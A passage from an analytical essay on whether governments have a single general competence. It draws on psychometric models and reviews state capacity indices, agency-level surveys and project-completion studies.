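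The drop comes entirely from learning about competence. An observer who already knew how competent the government was would learn nothing from the failure, because in this model everything else that affects the outcome is luck. Krakovna's reaction to the pandemic is close to this case, since it only mildly surprised her.

Rasch's model also gives an exact figure for how unusual an order reversal should be. The odds of success at a task are exp(competence − difficulty). If we divide the probability of passing only the harder task by the probability of passing only the easier one, the competence terms cancel and leave exp(−gap), where the gap is the difference in difficulty. With a gap of 2, this ratio is about 0.14. A government with competence midway between the two difficulties has a 7% chance of passing only the harder task and a 53% chance of passing only the easier one. Both chances are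 lower for a very strong government, which usually passes both tasks, and for a very weak one, which usually fails both, but the ratio is the same.

So reversals happen on a single dimension, but not often. Among governments that pass exactly one of two tasks two units apart in difficulty, about one in eight would pass the harder one. If the gap is one unit, more than one in four would.

A reversal may also mean that people misjudged which task was harder. Suppose an observer accepts that competence is a single factor and is sure that two tasks differ in difficulty by two units, but thinks either is equally likely to be the harder one. After seeing a government pass one and fail the other, this observer should be 88% confident that the failed task was harder. Only an observer with good independent grounds for the ranking should treat the reversal as strong evidence against a single factor.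 Such grounds are rare for governments. An examiner can measure how hard a question is by counting how many of thousands of pupils get it right. Very few governments have tried to produce a new vaccine within a year, so people have to judge its difficulty mostly by intuition. The same doubt applies to the American vaccines and tests of 2020, which look like a reversal.

A researcher could tell the explanations apart by comparing enough governments that attempted the same two tasks, but not from a single government's record. If people had misjudged the difficulty, most governments that passed only one task would have passed the supposedly harder one. If competence had several dimensions, some governments would repeatedly pass the harder task and fail the easier one across similar pairs of tasks, while others would follow the expected order.

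### Correlation without a common cause

Countries' scores could fit the one-factor model perfectly without a single competence producing them. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson used dice to show this for Spearman's theory in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916). Each die stood for one ingredient of ability, and each total stood for a boy's mark in a test. When two tests share some dice, their totals correlate. In Thomson's design, one test used 20 dice and another used 21, with five dice in common. The correlation is the number of shared dice divided by the square root of 20 × 21, or 0.244.

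Thomson made up ten tests from 145 dice. 109 of the dice counted in only one test each, and the other 36 counted in two to five, so none counted in all ten. He and his students threw the full set 36 times, once for each boy in an imaginary class. Spearman's test for a general factor gives a value of 1 when the fit is perfect. Thomson's dice scored 1.04 on it, and 1.01 on a stricter version. He calculated that it would take more than a thousand boys even to begin to distinguish his arrangement from one with a true general factor.

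A smaller example shows how this could happen with governments. Suppose that collecting taxes depends on good records and honest staff, vaccination on good records and transport, and policing on honest staff and transport. Suppose also that the three ingredients vary independently and by the same amount across countries, and that each counts equally. Any two domains then share one of their two ingredients, so they correlate at 0.5. A single factor with loadings of 0.71 would fit these correlations exactly, although no ingredient matters in all three domains.

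The difference matters to a forecaster who has to predict performance in a fourth domain. If a general factor produced the correlations, a country that does well at taxes, vaccination and policing has a good chance of doing well at anything else that depends on the factor. If shared ingredients produced them, the forecaster has to find out what the new task requires. A task that depends only on specialist laboratories would not correlate with the other three.

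Thomson did not claim to have disproved general ability. He warned against concluding "hastily and illogically" that it was a fiction, and noted that he had chosen his arrangement of dice on purpose. He later argued that abilities really consist of a great many small elements, or "bonds", and that each task draws a sample of them. Tredoux (2025), in *A gaggle of g's*, objects that this later theory is Spearman's in another form. Tredoux argues that if every bond can contribute to every task, each bond is already a piece of general ability, and Thomson has only divided the general factor into parts. Tredoux also shows that the correlation between two tasks in Thomson's theory is the product of two loadings, as it is in Spearman's. The abstract of *Measuring mental capacity*, a paper more sympathetic to Thomson, likewise describes the two models as statistically indistinguishable but radically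 different as accounts of how the brain works.

Tredoux's objection is weaker against the tax and policing example, where each ingredient is useless for one of the domains. Governments probably have some ingredients that help with very few tasks, such as a virus laboratory, and others that help with nearly all of them, such as money. The more a government's results depend on money and similar all-purpose resources, the less it matters whether we speak of a general factor or of many shared ingredients.

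Correlations can also arise when abilities help one another to grow. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), took their idea from ecology, where species in a lake may flourish together because each supports the others. They call this mutualism. In their model, each mental process grows according to the equation

growth of xᵢ = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ(xᵢ/Kᵢ) × (sum of Mᵢⱼxⱼ over all other processes j)

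Here xᵢ is the current level of process i, aᵢ is its growth rate, Kᵢ is the limit it would reach on its own, and Mᵢⱼ is the help it gets from process j. Growth stops when each process reaches its own limit plus the help it gets from all the others.

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 processes each. When the processes did not help one another and their limits were independent, the final levels hardly correlated. When the limits correlated at 0.5, as a general factor would make them, the levels correlated at about 0.5 and one factor fitted them well. The levels also correlated at about 0.5, and one factor again fitted well, when the limits were independent but every process helped every other a little, with the strength of each link, M, set at 0.05. The correlations stayed positive even when a fifth of the links were harmful. When processes helped others in their own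 group more than those in other groups, several narrower factors appeared beneath a general one.

Van der Maas and colleagues mention poor countries as a parallel, and ask whether those countries' crises have one underlying cause or come from many variables that affect each other. Parts of a state could plausibly strengthen each other. For example, taxes pay for police, who protect tax collectors, and schools supply literate officials, who in turn run better schools.

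Reformers would have more reason for hope under mutualism than under a fixed general factor. In the simulation with mutual help, raising the limit of one process by one unit eventually raises each of the other fifteen by about 0.19. If a common cause produced all the correlations, fixing one domain on its own would leave the others unchanged. But under mutualism, forecasters would also have reason to be cautious about new domains. The model's processes start out uncorrelated and become correlated only as they develop together. By analogy, how well a government first handles an unfamiliar task might have little to do with its record elsewhere, because older agencies would not yet have had time to help the new one.

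Mutualism predicts that the general factor becomes stronger as children grow, but psychological research has not supported this prediction well. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) reports a test on 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90. The general factor grew slightly stronger until about age 10, but much or all of the increase seemed to come from differences in the number of tests each age group took. The paper describes this as a failure to confirm the theory and notes important limitations in the data. The psychological literature contains no comparable test for states, which may well differ from children in this respect.

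### Experiments with small groups

Researchers have given small groups the same tasks under the same conditions, which nobody can do with two hundred governments. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, assigned 699 people at random to groups and asked whether a group that did well on one task did well on others. In the first study, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours. They brainstormed, solved visual puzzles, made joint moral judgements, planned a shopping trip and typed a text together. At the end, each group played checkers against a computer.

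The scores on the five tasks correlated positively, at 0.28 on average. One factor accounted for 43% of the variance and the next for 18%. A group's score on the first factor, which the researchers called collective intelligence, correlated at 0.52 with its result at checkers. In the second study, with 152 groups of two to five people, the first factor accounted for 44% of the variance.

The 43% is less impressive than it sounds, because with only five tasks the first factor would account for 20% even if the tasks were uncorrelated. The average correlation of 0.28 is easier to interpret. It corresponds to loadings of about 0.53, a little below those in the example at the start of this section. At that correlation, a group above the median on one task would also be above the median on another about 59% of the time.

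The correlation with checkers results was also unusually high. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* reports that in the second study, where the groups' final task was to design a building, their collective intelligence scores correlated with the results at only 0.28. In *g versus c*, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) combined eight samples totaling 857 groups and found an average correlation of 0.26 between the factor and further tasks, with a margin of error from 0.10 to 0.40. So a battery of tasks does help to predict performance on the next one, though about half as well as the first experiment suggested.

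Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, doubt that the factor exists. They reanalysed six published samples and found that it explained little of the variance in many of the tasks. They also argued that two flaws may have inflated even the weak correlations between tasks. First, some groups apparently made little effort, and a group that isn't trying will do badly at everything, which makes the tasks correlate whether or not any general ability exists. Second, the data were nested, with individuals inside groups.

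Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*. They took the supposed flaws to be members' effort and abilities, and denied that the data supported this explanation, but accepted that researchers needed better measures. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), a much larger analysis, pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and reported strong support for the factor. Woolley and Malone co-wrote it, so it was not an independent check. How a group worked together predicted its collective intelligence best, followed by its members' skill and then its make-up.

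More recent work makes a single factor look less likely. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, analysed a dataset of the same size and concluded that a hierarchy with three factors, for collective memory, attention and reasoning, explained the results better than the other models they tried. The kind of task also seems to matter. Groups that do well on one clearly defined task tend to do well on others, but researchers have needed several factors to explain performance on loosely defined tasks. Results conflict for groups that meet online. In *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines*, a replication, the first factor accounted for 49% of the variance among groups that met in person and 41% among groups that communicated only by text. Barlow, in *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups*, reports that performance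 depended more on what the task required and how the group communicated.

Researchers also dispute whether the factor is a property of the group itself. In the original experiments, members' average intelligence correlated with collective intelligence at only 0.15. Bates and Gupta (2016), in *Smart groups of smart people*, instead attribute the factor to members' own intelligence, which accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups in their studies. If they are right, the general factor in groups is mainly Spearman's general factor in individuals.

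Range restriction probably makes the experiments understate how consistent organisations are, because random assignment makes the groups more alike than real organisations, which choose their members and train them for years. But the groups had an advantage that most governments lack, since the same few people did every task. In a government, the people who collect taxes and the people who test for viruses have usually never met. The argument about effort is harder to dismiss for governments than for laboratory volunteers. A government that rarely tries hard at anything would produce the same correlations as one that cannot do better, but its record would be a poor guide to how it would handle a danger that made it try hard.

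## Do countries that score well on one measure of government score well on the others?

Researchers who compare governments have to rely on public records and expert ratings instead of experiments. In one of the broadest comparisons, Hanson and Sigman gathered 21 indicators for 1960 to 2015, with up to 163 countries in a single year and 94,135 data points in all.

The indicators cover three kinds of capacity: extractive (raising revenue), coercive (keeping order and defending the country's territory) and administrative (developing policies, delivering services and regulating business). Some are records, such as tax revenue as a share of national income or the number of years between censuses. Others are ratings by country experts or the staff of an organisation such as the World Bank, who judge how good a bureaucracy is or how far officials respect the law.

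Hanson and Sigman's model has the same form as Spearman's, with indicators in place of domains and a country's capacity in place of the general factor. Only the indicators can be observed, so a computer estimates capacity and its effect on each indicator together. It starts from several sets of guesses and adjusts each by repeated simulation. If all the starting points lead to the same answer, the researchers can trust it. They tried models with one, two and three dimensions, and only the one-dimensional model consistently reached a stable answer. They therefore give each country a single score for each year, which they call Capacity, and conclude that the three kinds of capacity are distinct in theory but hard to separate in practice.

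They give no correlations between the three kinds because they could not estimate each kind separately. Each indicator's correlation with the overall score is the best guide to how closely the parts of government are related. The table gives this correlation for twelve of the 21 indicators.

| Indicator | Type | Correlation with Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of national statistics | Checklist | 0.83 |
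| Quality of the bureaucracy | Rating | 0.81 |
| Rigorous and impartial administration | Rating | 0.80 |
| Law and order | Rating | 0.77 |
| State's monopoly on the use of force | Rating | 0.74 |
| Military spending per person | Record | 0.70 |
| Tax revenue as a share of national income | Record | 0.66 |
| Frequency of censuses | Record | 0.59 |
| Income taxes as a share of all taxes | Record | 0.57 |
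| Soldiers per 1,000 people | Record | 0.26 |
| Police officers per 1,000 people | Record | 0.03 |
| Trade taxes as a share of all taxes | Record | −0.67 |

The negative figure at the bottom fits the theory. Weak states rely on customs duties because these are easy to collect at a port, while an income tax requires detailed records on millions of people.

The median correlation between the 21 indicators and the Capacity score, ignoring sign, is 0.67. If we treat that as a loading, two typical indicators would correlate at about 0.45, and a country above the median on one would have about a 65% chance of being above the median on the other. This estimate is rough because each indicator helped determine the Capacity score, which inflates its correlation with that score, but errors in the data make the underlying capacities look less closely related than they are.

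Hanson and Sigman also tested whether Capacity predicts results in fields outside the index. They compared countries with the same income per person in 1960 and allowed for differences in democracy and taxation. A country with a Capacity score one point higher in 1960, which is about one standard deviation, had about 12 fewer infant deaths per 1,000 in 2010 and a life expectancy 5.3 years longer. Part of this difference may come from other influences on health, such as schooling or diet.

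Their result for online government is more useful to a forecaster because running government services online was a new task for every state. Among countries with equal incomes, those one point higher in Capacity scored about half a standard deviation higher on a United Nations index of online government. General capacity therefore carried over to at least one unfamiliar task, though that task was peaceful and mostly technical.

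### What a single score leaves out

A model with two or three dimensions can fail to reach a stable answer because there is only one dimension, or because the data have too many gaps to identify the others. A second test in *The State Capacity Dataset*, the appendix to Hanson and Sigman's paper, bears on which explanation is right. Hanson and Sigman filled the gaps in the data for 1995 to 2015 with statistical estimates, then ran a conventional factor analysis with three factors.

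Budget management, national statistics, public administration and tax collection loaded most heavily on the first factor. The state's monopoly on force, its authority over its territory, and law and order loaded on the second. The third consisted mainly of military spending and the number of soldiers. Hanson and Sigman stress that none of the three factors matches a capacity they had proposed, since taxation and administration share the first factor and coercion is split between the other two.

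That is a fair reading, but the result also counts against a single undifferentiated competence, because it suggests that running an office well and controlling a territory are partly separate abilities. They could still share a more general factor, since the method allowed the three factors to correlate. Even together, the three factors left unexplained 71% of the variance in how often countries hold a census and 59% of the variance in tax revenue as a share of national income.

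Military strength is the hardest capacity to classify. In *Measuring state capacity*, Hendrix (2010) distinguishes military capacity, bureaucratic and administrative capacity, and the quality and coherence of political institutions. But according to Hanson and Sigman, his factor analysis did not separate the first two, because military spending loaded highly on the same factor as good bureaucracy.

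This may be weaker support for a general factor than it looks, even though armies and tax offices do very different work. In Hanson and Sigman's data, military spending correlates with Capacity, but the number of soldiers barely does, and the number of police officers does not at all. Rich countries can spend more per person on almost everything, so Hendrix's result may reflect wealth more than military ability. Hanson and Sigman suggest that some rulers hire more soldiers and police because they are weak or threatened, and that training and equipment matter more than numbers. If so, the number of soldiers is a poor measure of coercive capacity, and its weak correlation with Capacity is poor evidence that coercion is a separate ability.

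### One thing under several names

Many researchers instead use the World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators, which score each country on six measures: citizens' voice and government accountability, political stability, government effectiveness, regulation, the rule of law and control of corruption. The six scores correlate strongly. *Cultural Diversity and Its Impact on Governance* (2021) cites Laura Langbein and Stephen Knack for the view that the scores measure the same broad concept, and notes that some researchers average them.

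In 2010, Langbein and Knack tested three explanations for the correlations among the six scores. The first is that all six reflect one underlying thing. The second is that some aspects of governance cause others, as when honest courts reduce corruption. The third combines the two. *Distinguishing Earth, Water, Fire, and Air* (Drumm 2015) reports that all three fitted the data equally well, and that Langbein and Knack concluded that the indicators were incoherent. Drumm objects that their regressions could only confirm that the scores are correlated, because the regressions assumed the direction of cause they were meant to test.

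If Drumm is right, Langbein and Knack did not show that the indicators are meaningless. But we still can't tell from the scores whether one general competence lies behind them, for the same reason that Spearman's test could not distinguish scores produced by a general factor from those Thomson produced with dice.

In a bachelor's thesis at Harvard, Drumm combined the World Bank's indicators with three other sets of country ratings and concluded that there are four factors. He named them effectiveness, "political gumption", absence of internal tensions, and popular support combined with an absence of external pressures. Effectiveness is how well the state carries out its decisions. By gumption he means a government's responsiveness to its citizens and its resourcefulness in trying to satisfy them.

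Only the first of Drumm's four factors is competence in the sense of state capacity. Gumption is closer to willingness, and the other two describe how difficult a government's circumstances are. His finding is therefore compatible with one general ability, though that ability would not determine results by itself. The factor names are his interpretation, since factor analysis only groups the scores.

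Rival indices of state capacity agree about as closely as the World Bank's six scores do. Seven popular ones correlated with one another at between 0.70 and 0.94 from 2005 to 2009, and a single component accounted for about 87% of their variance. This is much higher than the indicators in the table suggest, but the seven indices are alternative measures of the same broad thing, and some share sources. The 87% is therefore not the share of a government's performance in a new domain that its general competence explains.

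The indices also differ sharply on some countries. With every index rescaled to run from 0 to 1, Belarus in 2009 scored 0.84 on the State Fragility Index, which gives much weight to violence and war. It scored 0.13 on a rating of impartial administration by Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), an academic project that surveys country experts. Both scores are reasonable, because the Belarusian state kept firm control of its society but its officials did not apply the law impartially. Russia, Kazakhstan and Cuba also scored high on control and low on clean administration.

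The measures differed least for very weak states such as Somalia and very strong ones such as Denmark. They differed most for states in the middle, where a single score is most likely to hide an uneven record. The choice of measure can also affect research findings. On one index, state capacity rises with democracy among the more democratic states, whereas on V-Dem's rating it rises among the less democratic states and then levels off.

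### Do raters simply reward rich countries?

Most of the highest correlations in the table involve expert ratings, which could correlate even if the capacities themselves did not. A rater who knows that Denmark is rich and well regarded may give high marks to its courts, police and tax office without looking closely at any of them. Hanson and Sigman acknowledge in their appendix that a country's economic growth or history may affect an expert's impression of its bureaucracy. The problem is serious because Capacity correlates with the logarithm of income per person at 0.79, more closely than with most of its own indicators.

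Kurtz and Schrank, in *Conceptualizing and Measuring Institutions*, add that the World Bank's indicators give too much weight to the views of businesspeople, especially foreign ones. For example, the rule of law score includes surveys of what crime costs companies, and household surveys in which people report property crime more readily than violence. The score draws heavily on views about courts, police and contracts but mostly leaves out the inspectors who enforce rules on food, medicines, banking and pollution, so a government could enforce its safety laws badly without losing many points. Kurtz and Schrank also argue that the high correlations between scores for supposedly different aspects of governance may mean that the indicators fail to measure those aspects separately.

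Some of Hanson and Sigman's indicators are less open to this objection. The one that correlates most closely with Capacity is a World Bank checklist of national statistics, with 25 items such as whether the country has held a recent census or reports its child mortality. Such a checklist leaves little room for general impressions. Income taxes and census dates are also matters of record, but they correlate less closely with Capacity than most ratings do, as one would expect if reputation inflated the ratings somewhat. Another explanation is that records depend on what governments choose to do as well as what they can do.

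A better test uses the behaviour of officials who don't know they are being graded. For *Letter Grading Government Efficiency* (NBER, 2012), Chong, La Porta and colleagues posted ten letters to nonexistent businesses in each of 159 countries. Each envelope carried an American return address and a request to send it back. About 60% of the letters came back, after more than six months on average.

Rafael La Porta explains in Tuck School of Business' *A New Measure of Government Efficiency* that the experiment removes the common complications of bribery and politics. A postal worker in the Philippines can't ask a sender in the United States for a bribe, and nobody gains politically by throwing the letter away. The experiment also mostly removes the question of whether a government is willing to do the task, because handling undeliverable post is an ordinary duty of a post office.

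Hanson and Sigman compared the letter results with Capacity scores in 150 countries. Among countries with the same income per person, those scoring one point higher on Capacity returned about 21 percentage points more of the letters, about 69 days sooner. Among countries with the same Capacity score, income made no detectable difference to the share returned, and countries with twice the income per person returned letters only about 11 days sooner.

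Capacity predicted what happened to the letters better than income did. If raters had merely been rewarding wealth, Capacity should have added little to a prediction based on income. Reputation may still influence the ratings, but governments must partly deserve that reputation.

Capacity and income together accounted for 45% of the variation in the share of letters returned. Some of the rest is chance, since ten letters are a small sample. A country that returns 60% of such letters in the long run would return four or fewer out of ten about one time in six, and eight or more about as often. The results don't show that competence is equally general in harder work, because sorting post is a routine task that every state has practised for generations. Chong and colleagues conclude that both technology and the quality of management affect postal performance. Good management plausibly helps in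 many other domains, whereas a machine that reads addresses is useful in very few.

A second behavioural measure gives a similar result. In a census, people who don't know their exact age tend to give one that ends in a zero or a five. Melissa Lee and Nan Zhang used the number of rounded ages to measure how much a state knows about its citizens, reasoning that people learn their exact age when officials regularly ask for it. Countries with higher Capacity have fewer rounded ages, with a correlation of −0.74, and this holds after allowing for income.

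### Scores that do not move together

A general factor might be a fixed feature of a country, or it might change over time and raise or lower performance in every domain. Almost all the evidence so far compares countries with one another, so it can't show which is true. This matters for forecasting because a recent improvement in one domain suggests improvements in others only if the factor changes over time.

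*Marketplace of indicators* (Kołczyńska and Bürkner, 2021) compared four measures of the rule of law in 62 countries over 14 to 21 years. The measures came from the World Bank, V-Dem, the Democracy Barometer and the International Institute for Democracy and Electoral Assistance (IDEA). Each pair of measures correlated at between 0.83 and 0.95 when countries' scores were averaged over the whole period.

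Within a single country over time, the agreement almost disappeared for five of the six pairs of measures, which had average correlations between 0.04 and 0.19. The exception was V-Dem and IDEA, which use much of the same data and had an average correlation of 0.62. V-Dem and the Democracy Barometer had a significantly negative correlation in 13 of the 62 countries. In Austria after 2010, the rule of law deteriorated according to the Democracy Barometer but improved according to IDEA.

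These four measures do not match even though they measure the same thing, so the mismatch does not show that different parts of government move separately. Kołczyńska and Bürkner suggest that the data may be too noisy to show changes from year to year, which are usually tiny compared with the differences between countries.

Two measures of the same thing can correlate strongly across countries but weakly over time within one country. Suppose the true quality of the rule of law has a variance of 9 across countries, and each measure adds its own error, different every year, with a variance of 1. In any one year, the two measures correlate across countries at 9/10, or 0.9. If true quality within one country has a variance over time of only 0.1, the same two measures correlate over time in that country at 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09.

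Kołczyńska and Bürkner found a similar pattern when they split the measures into their components. The components correlated very highly across countries but much less within countries over time, sometimes hardly at all. Comparing components comes closer to testing whether different aspects of government improve together, but noise affects this comparison just as badly.

Changing how a measure is defined can also produce false trends. Kurtz and Schrank note that Italy's score for the rule of law fell from 0.97 in 1996 to 0.37 in 2006, just below Tunisia's. They doubt that Italy changed that much in ten years. In the meantime, the World Bank's researchers had revised their definition to emphasize courts and police more, and perhaps the informal relationships that matter in Italian business less. Anyone who believed the fall was real would have expected Italy to do much worse in its next crisis.

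Larger changes are easier to see. All four measures show that the rule of law in Poland declined after 2015. Brookings' *It's complicated* reports that many countries stay at much the same level of governance for decades, while a substantial minority improve or decline a great deal. Between 1975 and 2015, Hanson and Sigman's Capacity score rose most in Uganda, Bolivia and Rwanda. Somalia, Libya, Venezuela and Syria were among the countries where it fell most. In a civil war, tax offices, courts and clinics can all stop working at once, so a single factor that moves everything together is most believable for collapses. For a country in an ordinary decade, a forecaster should rely on its long-run standing and mostly ignore whether its latest score rose or fell.

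### Comparing rich states

Most of the governments whose decisions could affect the whole world are rich or powerful, so it matters whether the pattern holds among strong states. The same strong states seem to score near the top on different measures, though their order may vary from one measure to the next. Brookings describes Denmark, the other Nordic countries and New Zealand as world benchmarks across the dimensions of governance, and rival indices of state capacity give Western democracies such as France and Australia nearly the same scores.

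Some of the rankings in Hanson and Sigman's estimates for 2010 look odd. Denmark is first, Belgium fifth, the United States 14th, Singapore 22nd and Taiwan 26th. Portugal is two places ahead of Singapore, but few people who have dealt with both governments would rank Portugal higher, and Hanson and Sigman describe Singapore's bureaucracy as skilled and efficient.

One likely reason is that some indicators stop measuring ability once a state is strong. Hanson and Sigman note that where states can already tax effectively, the amount they collect reflects a policy choice. Worldwide, low tax revenue often means the government cannot reach its taxpayers, but in a rich state it usually means voters or leaders want low taxes. An index that rewards high revenue will therefore rank some capable governments too low.

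The correlations weaken further when only similar countries are compared (range restriction). If rich states differ in general capacity only a third as much as countries do worldwide, the correlation between two of Hanson and Sigman's typical indicators would fall from 0.45 to about 0.08 among rich states. Knowing whether the United States or Taiwan scores higher on one indicator could then be nearly useless for predicting which scores higher on another.

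A national score also averages over agencies that may differ widely, so political scientists such as Daniel Gingerich measure capacity agency by agency.

### Why capacities might grow together

The economists Timothy Besley and Torsten Persson argue that the worldwide pattern can arise without a single underlying ability, because investing in one part of the state increases the motive to invest in another. Their main examples are fiscal capacity, the power to raise taxes, and legal capacity, the power to enforce contracts and protect property.

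Suppose a reform of the courts would cost a government $20 million a year and raise national income by $100 million a year. If its tax office collects 10% of any extra income, the treasury takes in $10 million a year, less than the reform costs. If the tax office collects 30%, the treasury takes in $30 million and the reform pays for itself. A better tax office also brings in more money when good courts have already made the country richer. Some states will therefore build both and others neither, so the two capacities will correlate across countries.

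Hanson and Sigman find a similar argument in the work of the sociologist Charles Tilly, who traced the growth of European states to war. Rulers needed revenue for armies, so they built tax systems and provided public goods to raise it. Both accounts resemble mutualism, except that one capacity strengthens another through a government's decisions about what is worth building.

*State Capacity as a Conceptual Variable* argues that no single cause lies behind the measures that researchers group under "state capacity", and that better data would not reveal one because the problem is not measurement. Besley and Persson's theory shows how this could be true even though the measures are correlated. Under their theory, courts and tax offices would improve together without a general competence behind both.

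Their theory also implies that capacities grow together over time, at least in countries that invest heavily. The weak correlations within countries don't refute this, because the measures are too noisy to detect modest growth.

The theory gives less reason to expect competence in domains that bring the state little revenue. Better courts and roads increase tax revenue every year. A laboratory kept ready for epidemics costs money every year and brings in almost nothing until one arrives. A government with excellent courts and tax collectors can easily afford such a laboratory, but this mechanism gives it little reason to build one.

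## How much do agencies of one government differ?

For *Governance Indicators and the Level of Analysis Problem* (2012), Gingerich measured how much information about individual agencies is lost in a national score. He surveyed about 2,860 employees of 30 public agencies, 14 in Bolivia, ten in Brazil and six in Chile. The agencies included central banks, customs services, road builders, land reform institutes and supervisors of banks and pension funds. The three countries' bureaucracies had very different reputations, with Chile's the best and Bolivia's the worst, but were similar enough for one questionnaire to make sense in all three.

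Gingerich found that agencies within one country often differed far more than the three countries' public sectors did overall. That alone does not rule out ranking countries. Even if central banks were well run everywhere and land agencies badly run everywhere, Chile's agency could still outperform Bolivia's in every function. So Gingerich also compared agencies with the same function in different countries, and found that a country's general reputation was not particularly informative about which agency was more capable.

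The survey covered only three countries, too few to estimate how much countries differ in general. But Gingerich had picked countries with very different reputations, which should have made national differences easier to see.

### A spread that a general factor allows

Agencies of one government can differ widely even if there is a general factor. If performance in any two domains correlates at 0.45, roughly the figure for two typical indicators in Hanson and Sigman's index, 45% of the variation in performance lies between countries and 55% lies between domains within the same country. Whenever the correlation is below 0.5, agencies within a country will vary more than countries do. Gingerich's survey and the national indices therefore conflict less than they first appear to.

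At that correlation, a forecaster who knows only two countries' general competence can still predict better than chance which has the better agency for a given job. If the countries are one standard deviation apart in general competence, the more competent one will have the better agency about 74% of the time. If they are only a third of a standard deviation apart, as many pairs of rich states may be, the figure falls to 58%.

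Gingerich uses banking crises to show how a national average can mislead. Avoiding a crisis presumably depends much more on a country's bank supervisor than on its customs service, but researchers usually have only a rating of the whole bureaucracy. Suppose the quality of the bank supervisor correlates at 0.5 with avoiding crises and at 0.67 with the national rating. If the rest of the bureaucracy makes no difference, the national rating will correlate at only about 0.34 with avoiding crises. A researcher could then wrongly conclude that capable government hardly matters to banking, because the rating mostly reflects other agencies.

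Much larger surveys have since found a similar spread. *The Global Survey of Public Servants* (Schuster, Mikkelsen and colleagues, 2023) combined answers from over 1.3 million officials in more than 1,300 institutions in 23 countries. A later World Bank summary of the same name covers 1.4 million officials in 29 countries and reports that government varies far more within countries than across them on many aspects of public service. In the United Kingdom, for example, the share of officials satisfied with their pay ranges from fewer than two in ten in some organisations to more than eight in ten in others. That range is almost as wide as the range among all the governments in the survey.

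The British comparison somewhat exaggerates the importance of agencies. A national score averages over many organisations, so very high and very low scores cancel out, and national scores vary less than those of single organisations. The survey also measures attitudes and management practices rather than results. Officials can be content with their pay in an agency that achieves very little, and good staff can leave an excellent agency because it pays badly.

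### What agencies finish

Rasul and Rogger (2018), in *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, came closer to measuring results. They used independent engineers' assessments of how much of each project had been completed, covering about 4,700 projects by Nigerian public organisations. With Martin Williams, they then did a similar study of 3,628 projects and tasks in Ghana from 2015.

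*Management and bureaucratic effectiveness* (Rasul, Rogger and Williams, 2017), a policy brief covering both studies, reports that Nigeria's organisations never started 38% of their projects and fully completed only 31%. When the organisations were ranked by average completion rate, the one a quarter of the way from the top had a rate 189% higher than the one a quarter of the way from the bottom, or nearly three times as high. In Ghana, the same gap was only 22%.

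Rasul and colleagues describe the variation in both countries as huge, which is an exaggeration for Ghana. Part of the contrast between the countries comes from how they measured completion. The Nigerian scale starts at 0, but the Ghanaian one runs from 1 to 5, which makes percentage differences look smaller. For example, a score of 3.54 is 22% higher than a score of 2.9, but subtracting the minimum score of 1 from each raises the difference to 34%. The Ghanaian figures also come from the organisations' own quarterly and annual reports, and a weak organisation has reason to report more progress than it made. Ghana's agencies may really be more alike than Nigeria's, but the two percentages aren't enough to show this.

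A more serious objection is that some agencies have harder jobs. The Nigerian data show how much the type of project matters.

| Type of project in Nigeria | Organisations doing it | Never started | Fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dams | 14 | 79% | 10% |
| Canals | 12 | 70% | 5% |
| Boreholes | 18 | 44% | 37% |
| Buildings | 32 | 37% | 34% |
| Training | 26 | 20% | 42% |
| Research | 21 | 11% | 52% |

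An organisation that mostly builds dams will look much worse than one that mostly trains people, even if both are equally well run. The 189% gap is not adjusted for the type of work, so some of it reflects what the organisations had to do.

Several organisations did each type of project, however, so the researchers could compare organisations doing the same type. They surveyed officials about management and scored each organisation on the autonomy it gave staff and on its use of incentives and monitoring. In these comparisons, organisations that scored one standard deviation higher on autonomy were 16% more likely to complete a project in Nigeria and 27% more likely in Ghana. Organisations with more incentives and monitoring completed fewer projects in both countries.

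Differences between dams and training courses can't produce that result. Two boreholes may still differ in difficulty, for instance because one is in rockier ground. Cause and effect may also run the other way, if ministers leave successful organisations alone and watch failing ones closely. But organisations in each country work under the same civil service laws and supervisors and receive new staff from the same pool, so these shared conditions can't easily explain why some finish so much more than others.

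Measurement methods can distort comparisons between agencies as much as differences in task difficulty can. Employees may flatter their own agency, and customers may blame an agency for a law it merely enforces. *Why Are Some Public Agencies Less Corrupt Than Others?* (Recanatini, Prati and Tabellini, 2005) reduces this problem by using surveys of both employees and customers in eight developing countries. If both groups report the same difference between agencies, loyalty or resentment is less likely to explain it. But people deal with a tax office and a school for different reasons, and may judge them by different standards.

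### Who works in the agency

Researchers can use personnel records to compare agencies without asking anyone's opinion. Bersch, Praça and Taylor's *State capacity, bureaucratic politicization, and corruption in the Brazilian State* (2017) uses data on more than 326,000 civil servants to score each federal agency's capacity, its autonomy from politics, and the extent to which one party dominates it. According to Taylor's *State Capacity, Politicization, and Why it Matters in Brazil*, the project covered the 95 most significant agencies and matched civil service records with data from the electoral court.

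The researchers then compared the scores with corruption, because any agency can suffer from it, whatever its job. In a summary for general readers, Bersch, Praça and Taylor write that agencies with large numbers of political appointees are the most vulnerable. That could be because appointees bring corruption with them, or because politicians seek posts in agencies where there is more to steal. Either way, two agencies under the same president can have very different risks of corruption. But corruption is only one part of performance, since an honest agency may still be slow or badly informed.

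Giving an agency a special legal status does not reliably make it better. Brazil's governments have favoured regulatory agencies over others, hoping that greater power and independence would improve their work. *Does quantity mean quality?* tested this with a survey of over 3,200 people, and the results did not support the claims made for the regulators.

American evidence on appointees is similar to Brazil's. The political scientist David Lewis found in 2007 that federal programmes run by political appointees got lower grades than those run by career managers. The grades came from President George W. Bush's own budget office, which had little reason to embarrass his appointees. Career managers usually know their agency better and stay longer, which may explain the difference, but presidents may send appointees to programmes that are harder to run.

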